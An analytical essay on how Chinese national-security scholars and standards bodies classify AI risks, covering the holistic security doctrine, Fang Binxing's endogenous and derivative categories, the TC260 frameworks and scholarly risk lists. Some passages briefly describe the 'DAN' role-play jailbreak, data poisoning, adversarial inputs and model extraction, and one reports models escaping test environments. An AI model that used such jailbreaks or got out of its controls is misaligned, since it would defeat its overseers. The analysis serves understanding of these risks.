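# How Chinese national security scholars write about artificial intelligence

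## The security doctrine, the institutions and the vocabulary

Scholars at China's state think tanks, Party schools and universities write about artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, within an official doctrine. Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, introduced the doctrine on 15 April 2014 at the first full meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs. It is called *zongti guojia anquan guan*, usually translated as the "holistic national security concept". *Zongti* is also translated as "comprehensive", "overall" or "total", and *guojia* can mean "state" as well as "national", as the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2023) points out in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*.

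The doctrine holds that a country's security is one system under the Party's leadership, covering armies, borders, banks, grain, culture, the internet and now AI. Trouble in one field can spread to others, so officials should watch all of them together and act early. Scholars who write about AI therefore start by asking where its dangers could spread and how they would affect the Party's hold on power.

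### The doctrine

Two recent texts lay out the doctrine in full. One is an academic article by Fu Xiaoqiang, a vice-president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. The other is *China's National Security in the New Era*, a government white paper that the State Council Information Office published in May 2025. It is available in Chinese and in an official English version.

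Fu (2024), in *总体国家安全观的理论建构、实践探索与世界意义* (roughly, "The Holistic National Security Concept: Theory, Practice and Significance for the World"), condenses the doctrine into the formula "one-five-five". The "one" is a main line, which is to coordinate development and security. Next come five elements with fixed roles. People's security is the purpose, political security the foundation and economic security the base; military, technological, cultural and social security are safeguards, and international security is a support. The last "five" are pairs that officials should keep in balance:

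- external and internal security
- the security of territory and the security of citizens
- traditional threats, such as armies, and non-traditional ones, such as epidemics
- China's own security and the security it shares with other countries
- protecting security and actively shaping it

According to Fu, the elements have hardly changed since 2014. The Party's only change was to add technology to the safeguards in 2019. The main line, which pairs development and security, has become much more important; in 2014 it was only one of five pairs.

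"People's security" is the heading under which the government reports in the white paper on crime, workplace accidents, food and medicines, epidemics and pollution. It gives figures such as 0.44 homicides per 100,000 people in 2024 and 21,800 workplace accidents, 11 per cent fewer than the year before. "Political security" is narrower and centres on the security of state power and the political system, which for China means keeping the Communist Party in government and the socialist system in place. Greitens calls this regime security.

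The official doctrine holds that the purpose and the foundation cannot conflict, because the Party, the people and the country are an inseparable whole. Fu reaches the same conclusion from Marxist premises, arguing that a party that stands for the great majority has no special interests of its own, so whatever protects its rule also protects the people. Both arguments depend on the Party's interests matching the people's, and neither text considers a case in which they might differ.

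When officials have to rank the two, they put political security first. The white paper's section on it is titled "Taking Political Security as the Primary Goal", and the government adds that it plans security in every other field from that standpoint. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, goes further, calling political security the highest form of national security in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, an April 2024 article for the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*.

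The ranking matters for AI because, according to both the minister and the white paper, a problem that has nothing to do with politics can turn into a political one, and officials must prevent this. The Chinese text of the white paper uses a medical term, "cross-infection", for what officials should prevent, but the official English version omits it. On this reasoning, an AI failure far from politics, such as a wave of automated fraud or layoffs, can still count as a national security matter, since public anger may follow. The government names the relation between technology and employment as one that it has to manage.

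The relationship between development and security is harder to define. The white paper compares them to "the wings of a bird or the wheels of a cart", since growth funds security and security protects what growth has built. Fu is more candid about the strain between them. He writes that development means change, competition and risk, while security means stability and certainty, so a government that wants both faces a difficult choice. He cites the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued that modernity breeds stability but modernising breeds disorder. Fu believes China has resolved this tension through a "dynamic balance" in which development and security strengthen each other. He presents the Soviet Union as a warning because it put security ahead of development.

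The texts call for a balance between development and security but give officials no rule for when the two conflict. Greitens sees this as a practical problem. Local officials have numbers for economic growth but only vague, subjective measures for "protecting national security", and different agencies are likely to weigh the two goals according to their own missions. She also finds that party leaders used to put growth first but by 2023 were describing security as the precondition of development. According to China Policy's digest *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, a 2026 article by the CICIR researcher Chen Xiangyang explains the new prominence of security as a correction, because officials had long tended to favour development.

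Yet the opposite reading also has official support. The Chinese version of the white paper states that not developing is the greatest insecurity, a much stronger claim than the English version's "stagnation leads to insecurity".

Scholars can cite the doctrine to argue for restraining a dangerous AI system, or for building AI faster on the ground that China will be at risk if it falls behind. The government takes both positions in the white paper. It lists AI among the technologies in which China must become self-reliant and, a few pages later, among the emerging fields that have advanced faster than the means of governing them.

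Authors appeal to two limits on the doctrine when they argue against heavy regulation. First, the doctrine aims for relative security. Fu quotes the National Security Law, which defines national security as a condition *relatively* free of danger, together with the ability to keep it so. He writes that complete freedom from danger is an ideal, and that a state that chases it makes everyone else insecure. Second, the doctrine's scope is limited. Fu insists that "holistic" does not mean "everything", and the government denies in the white paper that it practices "over-securitization", or turning ordinary issues into matters of security.

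The second assurance is hard to reconcile with the official list of fields, which has kept growing. The list includes AI, and Chen Xiangyang's article adds "low-altitude security", for the airspace that drones use. Greitens notes that some Chinese scholars have warned of a trap of over-securitisation, but she expected the concept to keep expanding.

### Who writes, and for whom

CICIR is the institution closest to the security services. It dates from 1980, according to Lee's newspaper column *China's think tanks* (2020), and it studies world affairs broadly, with the United States as its main subject. Foreign sources amply document its tie to the Ministry of State Security, China's chief civilian intelligence agency. The fullest description is *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, an American government unit that analyses open sources.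 It reports that Chinese media rarely acknowledge the tie. Sources differ on how close the tie is. The Washington think tank CSIS, which translates Chinese policy writing, describes CICIR in one place as "affiliated with" the ministry and in another as one of its bureaus. NTI's *Liru Cui*, a short biography of a former CICIR president, mentions only the institute's "consulting services to the Chinese government".

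Those services are mostly hidden from the public. In May 2020, however, the press obtained an internal CICIR report warning Beijing that hostility after the coronavirus outbreak could lead to confrontation with the United States, as Lee recounts. The institute's researchers thus write for both the government and a wider audience, and outsiders normally see only what they publish for the latter, in books, newspapers and journals such as *Contemporary International Relations*.

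CICIR has a formal role in developing and promoting the doctrine. In April 2021 a research centre for the holistic national security concept opened in Beijing to develop the theory, explain it in China and abroad, and make suggestions to policymakers, according to Xinhua's *China sets up new national security research center* (2021). CICIR houses the secretariat, and the centre's first secretary-general, Yuan Peng, edited a series of books introducing the doctrine to the public, according to CCAS's *CICIR Sets Up Research Centre for Overall National Security Concept*. Fu is the centre's deputy secretary-general. His article reads like an exposition by someone whose job includes promoting the doctrine, so it is a good guide to what the doctrine contains but a poor guide to whether it works.

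In his article, Chen, who heads the parent ministry, lists AI with biology and data among the non-traditional risks that officials must control. But the five struggles he names for his own agencies are against subversion, foreign hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage, all of which involve an opponent. An AI system that goes wrong by accident fits none of them. Elsewhere in the article, Chen discusses AI mainly as a tool that the security agencies should adopt faster.

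The Central Party School trains the senior officials who run ministries and provinces. It also publishes the newspaper *Study Times*, in which its teachers and other contributors explain policy questions to cadres. Articles there have to be short and give officials some idea of what to do.

University departments are the newest of the three. In 2020 the Ministry of Education issued guidelines for teaching national security from primary school upwards, and the state made national security studies a "first-level discipline", a rank that gives a subject its own place in the official catalogue of fields. Greitens reports that several universities then set up departments, institutes or centres for it. Fu counts the new discipline among the achievements of the doctrine's first ten years. Scholars in the discipline need textbooks and a body of theory, which partly explains why so much of their writing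 on AI sorts things into categories.

Writers in all these places share certain habits. Rogier Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, comments on four translated documents in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* and calls them typical of how "state-adjacent experts" respond to a new technology. Such experts describe the technology's features and then assess the benefits and risks its use may bring. The pattern is so common that readers can infer little from it about how alarmed any one author is.

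### Two ambiguous words

English separates safety, which is freedom from accidents and other unintended harm, from security, which usually implies an attacker. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observes that Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*. The official English translation of the doctrine's central sentence describes the approach as "centered on the people's safety, grounded in political security", but both nouns are *anquan* in Chinese. The translators chose "safety" for the people and "security" for the state, a distinction the original doesn't make.

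A heading in the white paper on strengthening the *anquan* of networks, data and artificial intelligence uses the word once. The English translation reads "cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security", using both "safety" and "security" only for AI. A Chinese author who writes of "AI *anquan*" may mean a model that malfunctions, a model that hackers have broken into, or a country under threat from a rival's models. Often the author means all three and sees no need to separate them. Translating the term as "AI safety" can make such a text sound closer to Western research on dangerous AI than it is, while "AI security" can make it sound more hawkish.

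Neither English word suggests the political content that the Chinese term can carry. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and Party language, argues in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the Party's political goals remain central to how the state understands AI safety, and that parts of this understanding are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That is a critic's judgement, but it is consistent with the importance that the doctrine's own proponents give to political security.

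"Controllable", *kekong*, causes a different kind of confusion. The sentence "China must develop AI that is safe and controllable" could mean that China should be able to build and run its AI without foreign suppliers, or that the AI should obey the people who operate it.

The industrial meaning comes from the set phrase *zizhu kekong*, "self-reliant and controllable". In the white paper, the phrase describes the domestic production and supply system that China wants, and the official English shortens it to "self-reliant". The rough, more literal translation in *New White Paper* (Erickson, 2025) has "independent, controllable". It also includes an admission, omitted from the official English, that others still control some of the key core technologies China needs.

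The other meaning appears in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, a pledge by Chinese AI companies including Alibaba and Baidu. The companies promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in robots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The worry here is the machine's behaviour rather than a foreign supplier, and Chinese authors express the same worry with *shikong*, "loss of control".

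A model can be controllable in one sense and not the other. One that runs on Chinese chips and Chinese code is controllable in the industrial sense even if it doesn't follow its operators' instructions. An American model that follows every instruction is not controllable in the industrial sense, because Washington could cut off access to it. When an author calls for "controllable" AI without explaining the term, readers have to infer the meaning from the surrounding argument, which is sometimes ambiguous too.

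### The official decisions behind the texts

Scholars writing since the middle of 2024 rely most on one official line, a call to set up a system for supervising the *anquan* of AI. It appears in the decision on reform that the Party's Central Committee adopted at its Third Plenum on 18 July 2024 and that was published three days later (NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) gives the dates). Scholars also draw on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in 2023, and on the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee wrote to carry out the initiative (TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*). A second version of the framework came out in September 2025.

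The plenum line poses the usual translation problem, because the same few characters can fairly be translated as either "AI security" or "AI safety". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenums Resolution on Reforms* (2024) refers to an "AI security supervision system", while China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes the decision as a sign that "AI safety" had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda. It is also unclear how much of the system has been built. The English text of the white paper, published ten months after the plenum, says that China "has established" a system for regulating and assessing AI, but the Chinese verb, *goujian* ("to build"), has no tense and doesn't indicate whether the system is finished.

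## Fang Binxing's division between endogenous and derivative AI security

Fang Binxing, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is best known outside China for helping to build the Great Firewall, which filters the country's internet. His 2020 book *人工智能安全* ("Artificial Intelligence Security") proposed a way to divide up *anquan* as it applies to AI. Fang approaches the subject as a network engineer, starting with the machine and its weak points, whereas the holistic doctrine starts with the state and the fields it has to protect.

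The scheme has three parts, which Fang (2025) calls "AI for security", "AI security" and "AI safety" in a later English-language book, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*.

"AI for security" means using AI to protect something else. In a lecture on the subject, Ji Xiaoyu of Zhejiang University mentions a system that detects fraudulent phone calls with 90 per cent accuracy and a Google filter that recognises 99.9 per cent of spam and phishing emails.

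Fang calls "AI security" endogenous security (*neisheng anquan*, where *neisheng* means roughly "arising within"), which concerns weaknesses in the AI system itself. He calls "AI safety" derivative security (*yansheng anquan*), which concerns harm the system does to people, property or society outside it.

The English terms for Fang's division vary, even among his co-authors. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Fang co-wrote, translates the endogenous half as "internal safety" and keeps "security" for attacks from outside. Official translators prefer "inherent". The Chinese is *neisheng* in both cases, so a reader who relies on the English could easily mistake one idea for several.

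### Five places where an AI system can fail

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security*, a chapter that Fang co-wrote for the English book, name five components of an AI system and argue that a weakness in any of them endangers the whole. Other Chinese sources supply an example for each:

- Data: an attacker slips false examples into the material from which a model learns, so that it learns the wrong thing.
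- Framework, meaning the software library with which developers build models: in September 2020 the Chinese security company 360 disclosed 24 flaws in TensorFlow, Google's widely used library, according to the references in another Chinese book on AI security.
- Algorithm, the procedure by which the system learns and decides: an attacker who knows the design calculates a tiny change to an input that makes the output wrong.
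- Model, the finished product of training: a rival sends it a great many queries and uses the answers to build a close copy.
- Operation, the running service: a flood of simultaneous requests uses up its computing power and shuts out ordinary users.

The components overlap. An attack that makes a tiny change to an input exploits both the general algorithm and the particular trained model, so an engineer could reasonably list it under either.

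### A misled car

An example from Ji's lecture shows how endogenous and derivative security are connected. Someone slightly alters the pattern on a stop sign, and a self-driving car's camera system reads it as a green light, so the car drives on.

The endogenous problem is that the recognition model gives a wrong answer when the pattern on a sign changes slightly. This weakness exists even if the car never leaves the laboratory. Engineers can work on it directly, for instance by training the model on altered signs or checking the camera's readings against a map.

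Derivative harm begins when the car enters the junction. Its severity depends on factors that no test of the model would capture, such as the car's speed, the traffic, whether a driver is ready to brake and how many other cars run the same software. The remedies are also different and include speed limits, emergency brakes, insurance and recalls, most of which would help even if nobody found out why the model misread the sign.

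Fang's division is most useful here because it separates a fault from its consequences. This keeps people from assuming that a more accurate model is the only protection, and it explains why a fault that matters very little in a photo album can matter a great deal in a vehicle.

### Machines that act

Fang separately discusses AI-driven machines that can act on their surroundings, which his English book calls "artificial intelligence actants" (AIAs). According to the publisher's description, he analyses the security problems these machines may cause, proposes a "safety hoop" for them and sets out methods for assessing and detecting them.

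A machine that escapes control fits best on the derivative side of Fang's scheme, because the danger is what it does to the world. The book's last chapter (Gu and Fang 2025, *The Future of AI Security*) likewise discusses how people can "prevent and control AI safety threats", and "safety" is the English word the book reserves for derivative harm. The cause may still be endogenous if the machine escaped because of a flaw in training.

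The hoop seems to restrain the machine from outside rather than repair it from within. Its Chinese name, *gu*, is also the word for the band in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves. The idea has since entered policy research. Jia and colleagues list among their grants a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on a "safety hoop" model for national supervision of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

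### The other meaning of "endogenous security"

In Chinese computer science, "endogenous security" can also mean nearly the opposite: protection built into a system's design. Wu Jiangxing, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is the best-known advocate of this approach. His "mimic defence" runs several differently built versions of a program in parallel and compares their results. An attack that exploits a bug in one version will probably fail against the others, so the system can detect the mismatched result and replace the affected version.

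Fang uses "endogenous security" to mean a set of problems to find and fix, while Wu uses it to mean a property that engineers build in so that undiscovered problems do less damage. A sentence such as "China must strengthen the endogenous security of AI" could therefore support spending on testing models, in Fang's sense, or on redesigning the systems around them, in Wu's.

Some official language is closer to Wu's sense. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, argued in a January 2026 report that AI can develop well only with a "safety core" embedded in its "development flywheel".

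### Sorting 523 cases

Jia and colleagues give the most detailed account of how Fang's circle applies such categories to actual incidents. They collected cases from research papers, technical reports and a database of AI accidents, and turned them into 523 standard "risk label cards" covering January 2021 to December 2024. About 40 per cent of the cases are American and 27 per cent Chinese.

Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, assessed each case, and human experts reviewed only the cards on which the models disagreed. In a trial on 100 cases, this procedure raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.74, for human labelling alone, to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is stronger evidence that the labels are consistent than that they are correct, because language models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, in which case no human reviews the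 card.

Jia and colleagues use two categories, endogenous and application, with no derivative one. Endogenous risks come from a model's own characteristics, defects or unexpected spontaneous behaviour, usually without outside malice. Application risks come from people who attack or abuse the system. The cases divide almost evenly, 255 to 268. The team compares the endogenous half to a model's constitution and the application half to its immunity, and recommends strengthening the first and keeping enemies away from the second.

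They also describe endogenous risks as frequent but mostly moderate, and attacks as rare but severe. The even split can't be used to check this, because the cards are a filtered collection of known cases rather than a sample of everything that goes wrong.

The paper shares a key term with Fang's books but classifies weaknesses differently. The English book sorts them by where they lie, while the paper sorts them by who triggers them. Data is one of the book's five components, so the book treats poisoned training data as an endogenous problem. The paper treats it as an application risk because an attacker poisoned the data.

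The division can be awkward to apply, as one of the team's own cards shows. The card describes the "DAN" trick, short for "do anything now", in which a user gets around ChatGPT's rules by telling it to play a character that has none. The causes listed are nearly all internal: too few examples of such tricks in training, a conflict between following instructions and staying safe, and a system that misclassifies the role-play as harmless creative writing. Yet the card places the case under application security because a user has to type the prompt.

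Jia and colleagues also change their definition of application risk within the paper. They first include well-meaning users, mistaken use and changes in the environment among its outside causes, but later require a clear intention to attack. The later definition excludes cases where someone innocently relies on a chatbot for a task beyond its ability.

After sorting the risks, the team grades them with a modified version of DREAD, a scoring method from software security. Experts give each risk a score from 1 to 9 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Two formulas combine the scores:

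- impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- probability = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

The worked example is a search engine's chatbot that answered questions about the 50 most common prescription drugs. Only 54 per cent of its 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22 per cent could lead to serious harm or death. Jia and colleagues give this case 9 for damage and 9 for affected users, so its impact is 9. Scores of 7, 8 and 6 on the other measures produce a probability of 7.2. Both figures fall in the top band, so the risk is "high".

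Obvious faults score high on discoverability and well-hidden ones score low, so a fault that is harder to find gets a lower grade. This makes some sense for attacks, because an attacker first has to find the flaw. It makes much less sense for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in fluent prose, which is dangerous because patients can't tell that the advice is bad. Jia and colleagues recognise this when they discuss false answers, and write that low discoverability combined with high damage raises the impact rating. But their formula for impact doesn't include discoverability, and in their formula for probability, low discoverability lowers the result.

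The team leaves catastrophic risks out of the grading because, it says, they are extremely unlikely, have complex causes and need specialists to study them case by case. It says three levels are enough because language models still run in controlled environments and behave predictably. That judgement now looks wrong, since the government-backed framework of September 2026 records models that broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems.

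### The official Framework, 2024 to 2026

The cybersecurity standards committee TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's most influential AI standards body, has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Framework is guidance without legal force, but regulators can still use it to assess companies, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng points out in a television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

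In version 1.0, TC260 sorted risks into two groups. "Inherent" risks (*neisheng* in Chinese) come from models and algorithms, data, and the AI system's software, computing hardware and supply chain. "Application" risks are cyberspace, real-world, cognitive or ethical. Cyberspace risks include leaks and automated hacking, and real-world risks include accidents, crime and help with making weapons. Cognitive risks cover "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their tastes, and the use of fake content to influence foreign countries. Ethical risks cover discrimination, disruption of the social order and AI that becomes uncontrollable.

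Version 2.0 kept the overall structure, refined the classification and introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Wen says the main addition is derivative risks, including effects on jobs and ethics. English summaries can obscure this change. The last group in Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) is "broader societal risks", but it consists of disinformation, crime and weaponisation, which the committee had classed as application risks a year earlier.

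TC260 prepared its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework sorts AI risks into three groups and gives a reason for each. Inherent risks are the technical defects AI has as a product of information technology. Application risks are the mistaken, excessive or malicious uses it is open to as a tool of production. Derivative risks arise because AI, as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, affects social structure, the environment, culture and ethics and may even escape human control.

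The committee's translators, like Fang's co-authors, were inconsistent. They translated *yansheng*, the Chinese term for the last group, as "secondary" in the heading of the risk list and "derivative" in the heading of the countermeasures.

For inherent risks, the official categories match Fang's quite closely. Version 3.0 lists models, algorithms, data, computing facilities, and the environment in which the system runs. The book treats development frameworks as a separate component, while Version 3.0 includes faulty frameworks among the risks of the running environment. For derivative risks, the match is mostly in wording. The table classifies seven risks using the definitions in Fang's books and compares the results with the other schemes.

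| Risk | Fang's books | Jia and colleagues | Framework 1.0 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model invents false facts | endogenous | endogenous | inherent | inherent |
| Poisoned training data | endogenous | application | inherent | inherent |
| Input altered to fool the model | endogenous | application | inherent | inherent |
| Car or robot injures someone | derivative | counted as damage, no category | application | application |
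| Upheaval in work and society | unclear | background factor | application | derivative |
| AI escapes human control | derivative | catastrophic cases left out | application | derivative |
| Foreign state cuts off chips | unclear | absent | inherent | inherent |

Fang counts any harm outside the system as derivative, including an injury to one pedestrian. TC260 classes that injury as an application risk and reserves "derivative" for effects on society or humanity as a whole. Version 3.0 therefore splits the case of the misled car between two categories, neither of them derivative. The altered input is an inherent risk of the model, while the car's distorted view of the road and the resulting injury are application risks of "embodied intelligence", meaning AI with a physical body.

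TC260 calls a foreign ban on chip exports an *inherent* risk of AI, although the risk comes from another government's decision and the system itself may have no faults. The label makes sense only if the supply chain counts as part of the system, a view that suits a country worried about depending on others.

The official categories and those of Fang's circle have also moved in opposite directions. TC260 began with inherent and application risks in 2024 and added a derivative group in 2025. Jia and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2025 and used the two-part split of version 1.0, even though one of them was the scholar associated with derivative security. This may be partly because their paper has a narrower subject, language models. The shared vocabulary isn't enough to show that the committee took its scheme from Fang.

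### Harm without a fault

Suppose a company replaces several hundred call-centre staff with an AI system that answers every customer correctly. None of the five components has failed, nobody has attacked or misused the system, and it remains under control. If derivative harm has to start from a flaw, misuse or loss of control, the scheme doesn't cover these job losses, even though Chinese officials regard unemployment as a possible source of political trouble.

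TC260 avoids this gap in version 3.0 by defining derivative risks through their effects, but the resulting category covers risks that have little in common. Damage to the environment, changes in culture and an AI that escapes human control have different causes and call for different remedies. In the Chinese text, the category takes up only about two of the eleven pages on risks and roughly one of the six pages on technical measures.

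Systems that do what their owners want are hard to fit into the other categories too. A recommendation service that creates an information cocoon may be working very well by its operator's standards. In version 1.0, TC260 also warns that people can use AI to analyse behaviour and status and then sort whole groups for discriminatory treatment, but it doesn't say who would do this. Its list of risks includes government staff pasting confidential material into a chatbot, but not accurate surveillance by the authorities.

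Harm can also come from the way machines interact. In version 3.0, the committee describes groups of robots or vehicles in which unplanned collective behaviour or one unit's failure spreads through the whole network, and it classes this as an application risk. But where the behaviour is truly collective, an inspector could check each machine, find nothing wrong and miss the danger.

Li, Qi and Fang handle such cases better in *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They borrow a model that ecologists use to study how a source of stress, such as a pollutant, reaches living things and affects them. In their version, generative AI is the source of stress and society is the environment. They propose measuring how faithful the system's output is, how deeply the system has penetrated infrastructure, how readily users accept its answers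 and how well the authorities can steer the process.

Researchers applied the framework to AI that assists doctors and identified "informal penetration" as one of the important risks. The phrase suggests tools that spread through a hospital without anyone formally adopting them. Doctors could come to depend on such a tool even if it is accurate and secure.

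## Three lists of AI risks to national security, from 2018, 2023 and 2024

Unlike Fang, scholars of international relations and public policy usually list the state interests that AI could damage. Three such lists date from 2018, 2023 and 2024, and only the first came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

### The authors and their categories

Feng Shuai and Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank, wrote the 2018 article. By October 2023 Feng was assistant director of the think tank's institute for strategic and security studies, and Lu was deputy director of its institute for public policy and innovation, according to *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building International Rules for AI Development"), a report they wrote with five colleagues. Only an abstract of the 2018 article was available. It doesn't show how much space each risk gets or what evidence supports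 it, so the table leaves the 2018 list unranked.

Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong of Huaqiao University published *A Reshaped World?* in the *Journal of International Security Studies* in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT appeared.

Yang Xiaoguang and Chen Kaihua wrote an article for the magazine *National Governance* in 2024. The blog post *To Serve Man* (2024) reprints it with a rough translation. Yang is a researcher in mathematics and systems science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chen is a distinguished professor of public policy at the academy's university and deputy director of a research centre on frontier technology.

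The table also marks where the lists mention AI beyond human control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, defines "loss of control" as either a machine ceasing to follow set rules or people's wishes, or people losing the ability to steer and manage it.

| List | Categories in the authors' order | AI beyond human control | Rank and space |
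|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Lu (2018) | not ranked (abstract only) | not assessed | not assessed |
| Huang and Yao (2023) | 1. public opinion; 2. data leaks and ideological infiltration; 3. unequal power among states; 4. weapons and cognitive warfare; 5. legal gaps and crime; 6. unemployment | absent | none |
| Yang and Chen (2024) | 1. national competitiveness; 2. technical security; 3. network security; 4. economy and society; 5. ideology | partly, as faulty machines and "derivative disasters" | last of three items in the third category; four sentences |

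Neither the 2023 pair nor the 2024 pair calls its first category the gravest, so the order of the categories is only weak evidence of what worries them most.

Before their list, Huang and Yao sketch a second ordering, with political, economic and military security at the centre because AI creates a wide range of new issues there. Network, nuclear and homeland security form a middle ring, where AI mainly strengthens what already exists, and the remaining fields are more loosely connected. This ordering follows the holistic doctrine in dividing security into fields, but it has little effect on the list. The list has no category for nuclear or homeland security, and it puts unemployment last, though unemployment is surely part of economic security.

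### How data gets out

Huang and Yao describe several ways in which AI could expose a country's information, the simplest being that people type it in. A government that wants useful advice from ChatGPT has to "feed" it documents, which the system might store or pass on. Ordinary users' questions also reveal their interests, their way of speaking and sometimes their identity. With enough conversations, a foreign state could profile a whole group and aim propaganda at it.

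Companies also collect training data without asking the people it describes. Design flaws may let outsiders obtain payment details, home addresses, taxi records and chat logs. The public can't see how companies clean the training data or whether they keep it after training.

Huang and Yao also describe a danger that doesn't require a leak. A government could use AI to collect scattered facts about another country's port shipments and movements of important resources. Each fact may be harmless, but together they could show that the country is preparing for war. Huang and Yao conclude that states with weak technology will become "unilaterally transparent" to strong ones.

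These dangers call for different defences. A rule against putting official documents into a foreign chatbot would prevent the first but not the last, for which a government would have to restrict facts that it now publishes or that shipping companies can observe. The two also differ in when data crosses a border. An American company runs ChatGPT, so a message from a user in another country crosses a border when the user sends it. Shipping records may have been abroad for years, and only the ability to make sense of them is new.

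Yang and Chen place data under technical security and discuss it much more briefly. They write that models need large amounts of data from individuals, companies and organisations, some of it sensitive to the state, and that wide use brings excessive collection, theft, leaks and misuse. They mention cross-border data only among their remedies, as something an international alliance on AI technology should guard against.

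Neither pair describes a case in which an AI system exposed a state secret. Huang and Yao's strongest real example is Italy's ban on ChatGPT over personal privacy, which is evidence that one regulator took the privacy risk seriously. For state secrets, they argue that nobody can rule out that ChatGPT stores and transmits data, because it is a "black box". But a model is a black box because people can't easily explain how it arrives at an answer. Whether the company keeps its users' messages is a separate question that depends on its servers and policies, and an auditor could check those without understanding the model.

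Huang and Yao also treat conversation as learning, with ChatGPT correcting itself as people talk to it. But the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it answers. A secret typed into it reaches a later model only if the company saves the conversation and trains on it. The risk is real, but it depends much more on what the company does with conversations than they suggest.

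### Jobs as a security problem

Huang and Yao call managing employment risks an important part of national security governance. They write that earlier automation replaced low-end factory work, while generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) threatens jobs in which people apply fixed procedures to large amounts of similar information. Their example is routine news writing, which a system can do once it has the rules of a news story and a way to collect facts. They expect an unpredictable wave of unemployment, with AI later taking over more fields and leaving mainly jobs that need original thought or adaptability.

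They support this with two forecasts. OpenAI estimated in March 2023 that GPT models would affect some tasks for about 80 per cent of American workers. Goldman Sachs found that AI could automate part of the work in about two-thirds of American and European jobs, and all of it in up to a quarter.

The OpenAI figure and most of the Goldman Sachs figure measure exposure, meaning how much work AI could affect. An accountant whose software takes over some tasks may lose the job, do it faster or take on more clients, and a count of affected tasks doesn't show which of these will happen. Neither forecast covers China, where the mix of farm, factory and office work is different.

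Yang and Chen see a threat to jobs in labour-intensive manufacturing, and also in industrial design, drug development, materials science and information services. They warn, without giving figures, that job losses on this scale could produce worldwide structural unemployment, in which people can't find work because the economy no longer needs their skills.

They add two slower kinds of damage. People who rely on AI may think less for themselves, and those who use it well may gain resources and power while others fall behind. For example, they say Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will hold back students' abstract logic and critical thinking, but they cite no research on students to support this.

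Both pairs classify unemployment as a security matter because it could destabilise society, which fits the official worry that trouble in one field will spread to politics. But neither pair examines how job losses would lead to unrest. Huang and Yao put "social stability" in the heading of their section on jobs but discuss only jobs. They don't say how many layoffs would cause unrest, or whether retraining and unemployment benefits would prevent it.

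### Companies and countries that pull ahead

Huang and Yao worry about market concentration much more for its effect on governments than for its effect on prices or competition. A few companies, such as Google and Microsoft, control the core technology of generative AI, and officials have little part in developing it. As these companies start to provide services that the state used to provide, the state comes to depend on them, and Huang and Yao fear that the companies could end up "hijacking" national power.

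Their proposals partly conflict with this worry. They regard competition among Chinese technology companies as wasteful and want the companies to pool data and computing power. They point out that sharing costs would help smaller companies enter the market, but don't discuss the possibility that it could also consolidate the industry under a few large companies.

On the gap between countries they offer a fuller argument, which they call a "Matthew effect", after the Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more. It runs as follows:

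1. Developing countries take part in the world economy mainly through cheap labour and natural resources.
2. AI can replace labour, so cheap labour loses some of its value.
3. Advanced AI needs infrastructure and years of investment, so countries that start late fall further behind, especially if they can't freely buy chips.
4. They can then learn from the leaders and become dependent on them, or accept the industries that the leaders no longer want and miss the new technology.

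The leaders set technical standards, and their methods shape everyone else's research. Huang and Yao expect a "winner takes all" outcome. They see the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the Group of Seven rich democracies discuss common rules, as an attempt to set the rules before others do.

The first three steps are plausible, but they are not enough to support the conclusion. Huang and Yao write in the same article that ChatGPT helps low-skilled workers narrow the gap in quality with high-skilled ones, but they don't connect this claim to their conclusion. If the claim is right, countries with many low-skilled workers might gain a good deal from ChatGPT, even without building their own models.

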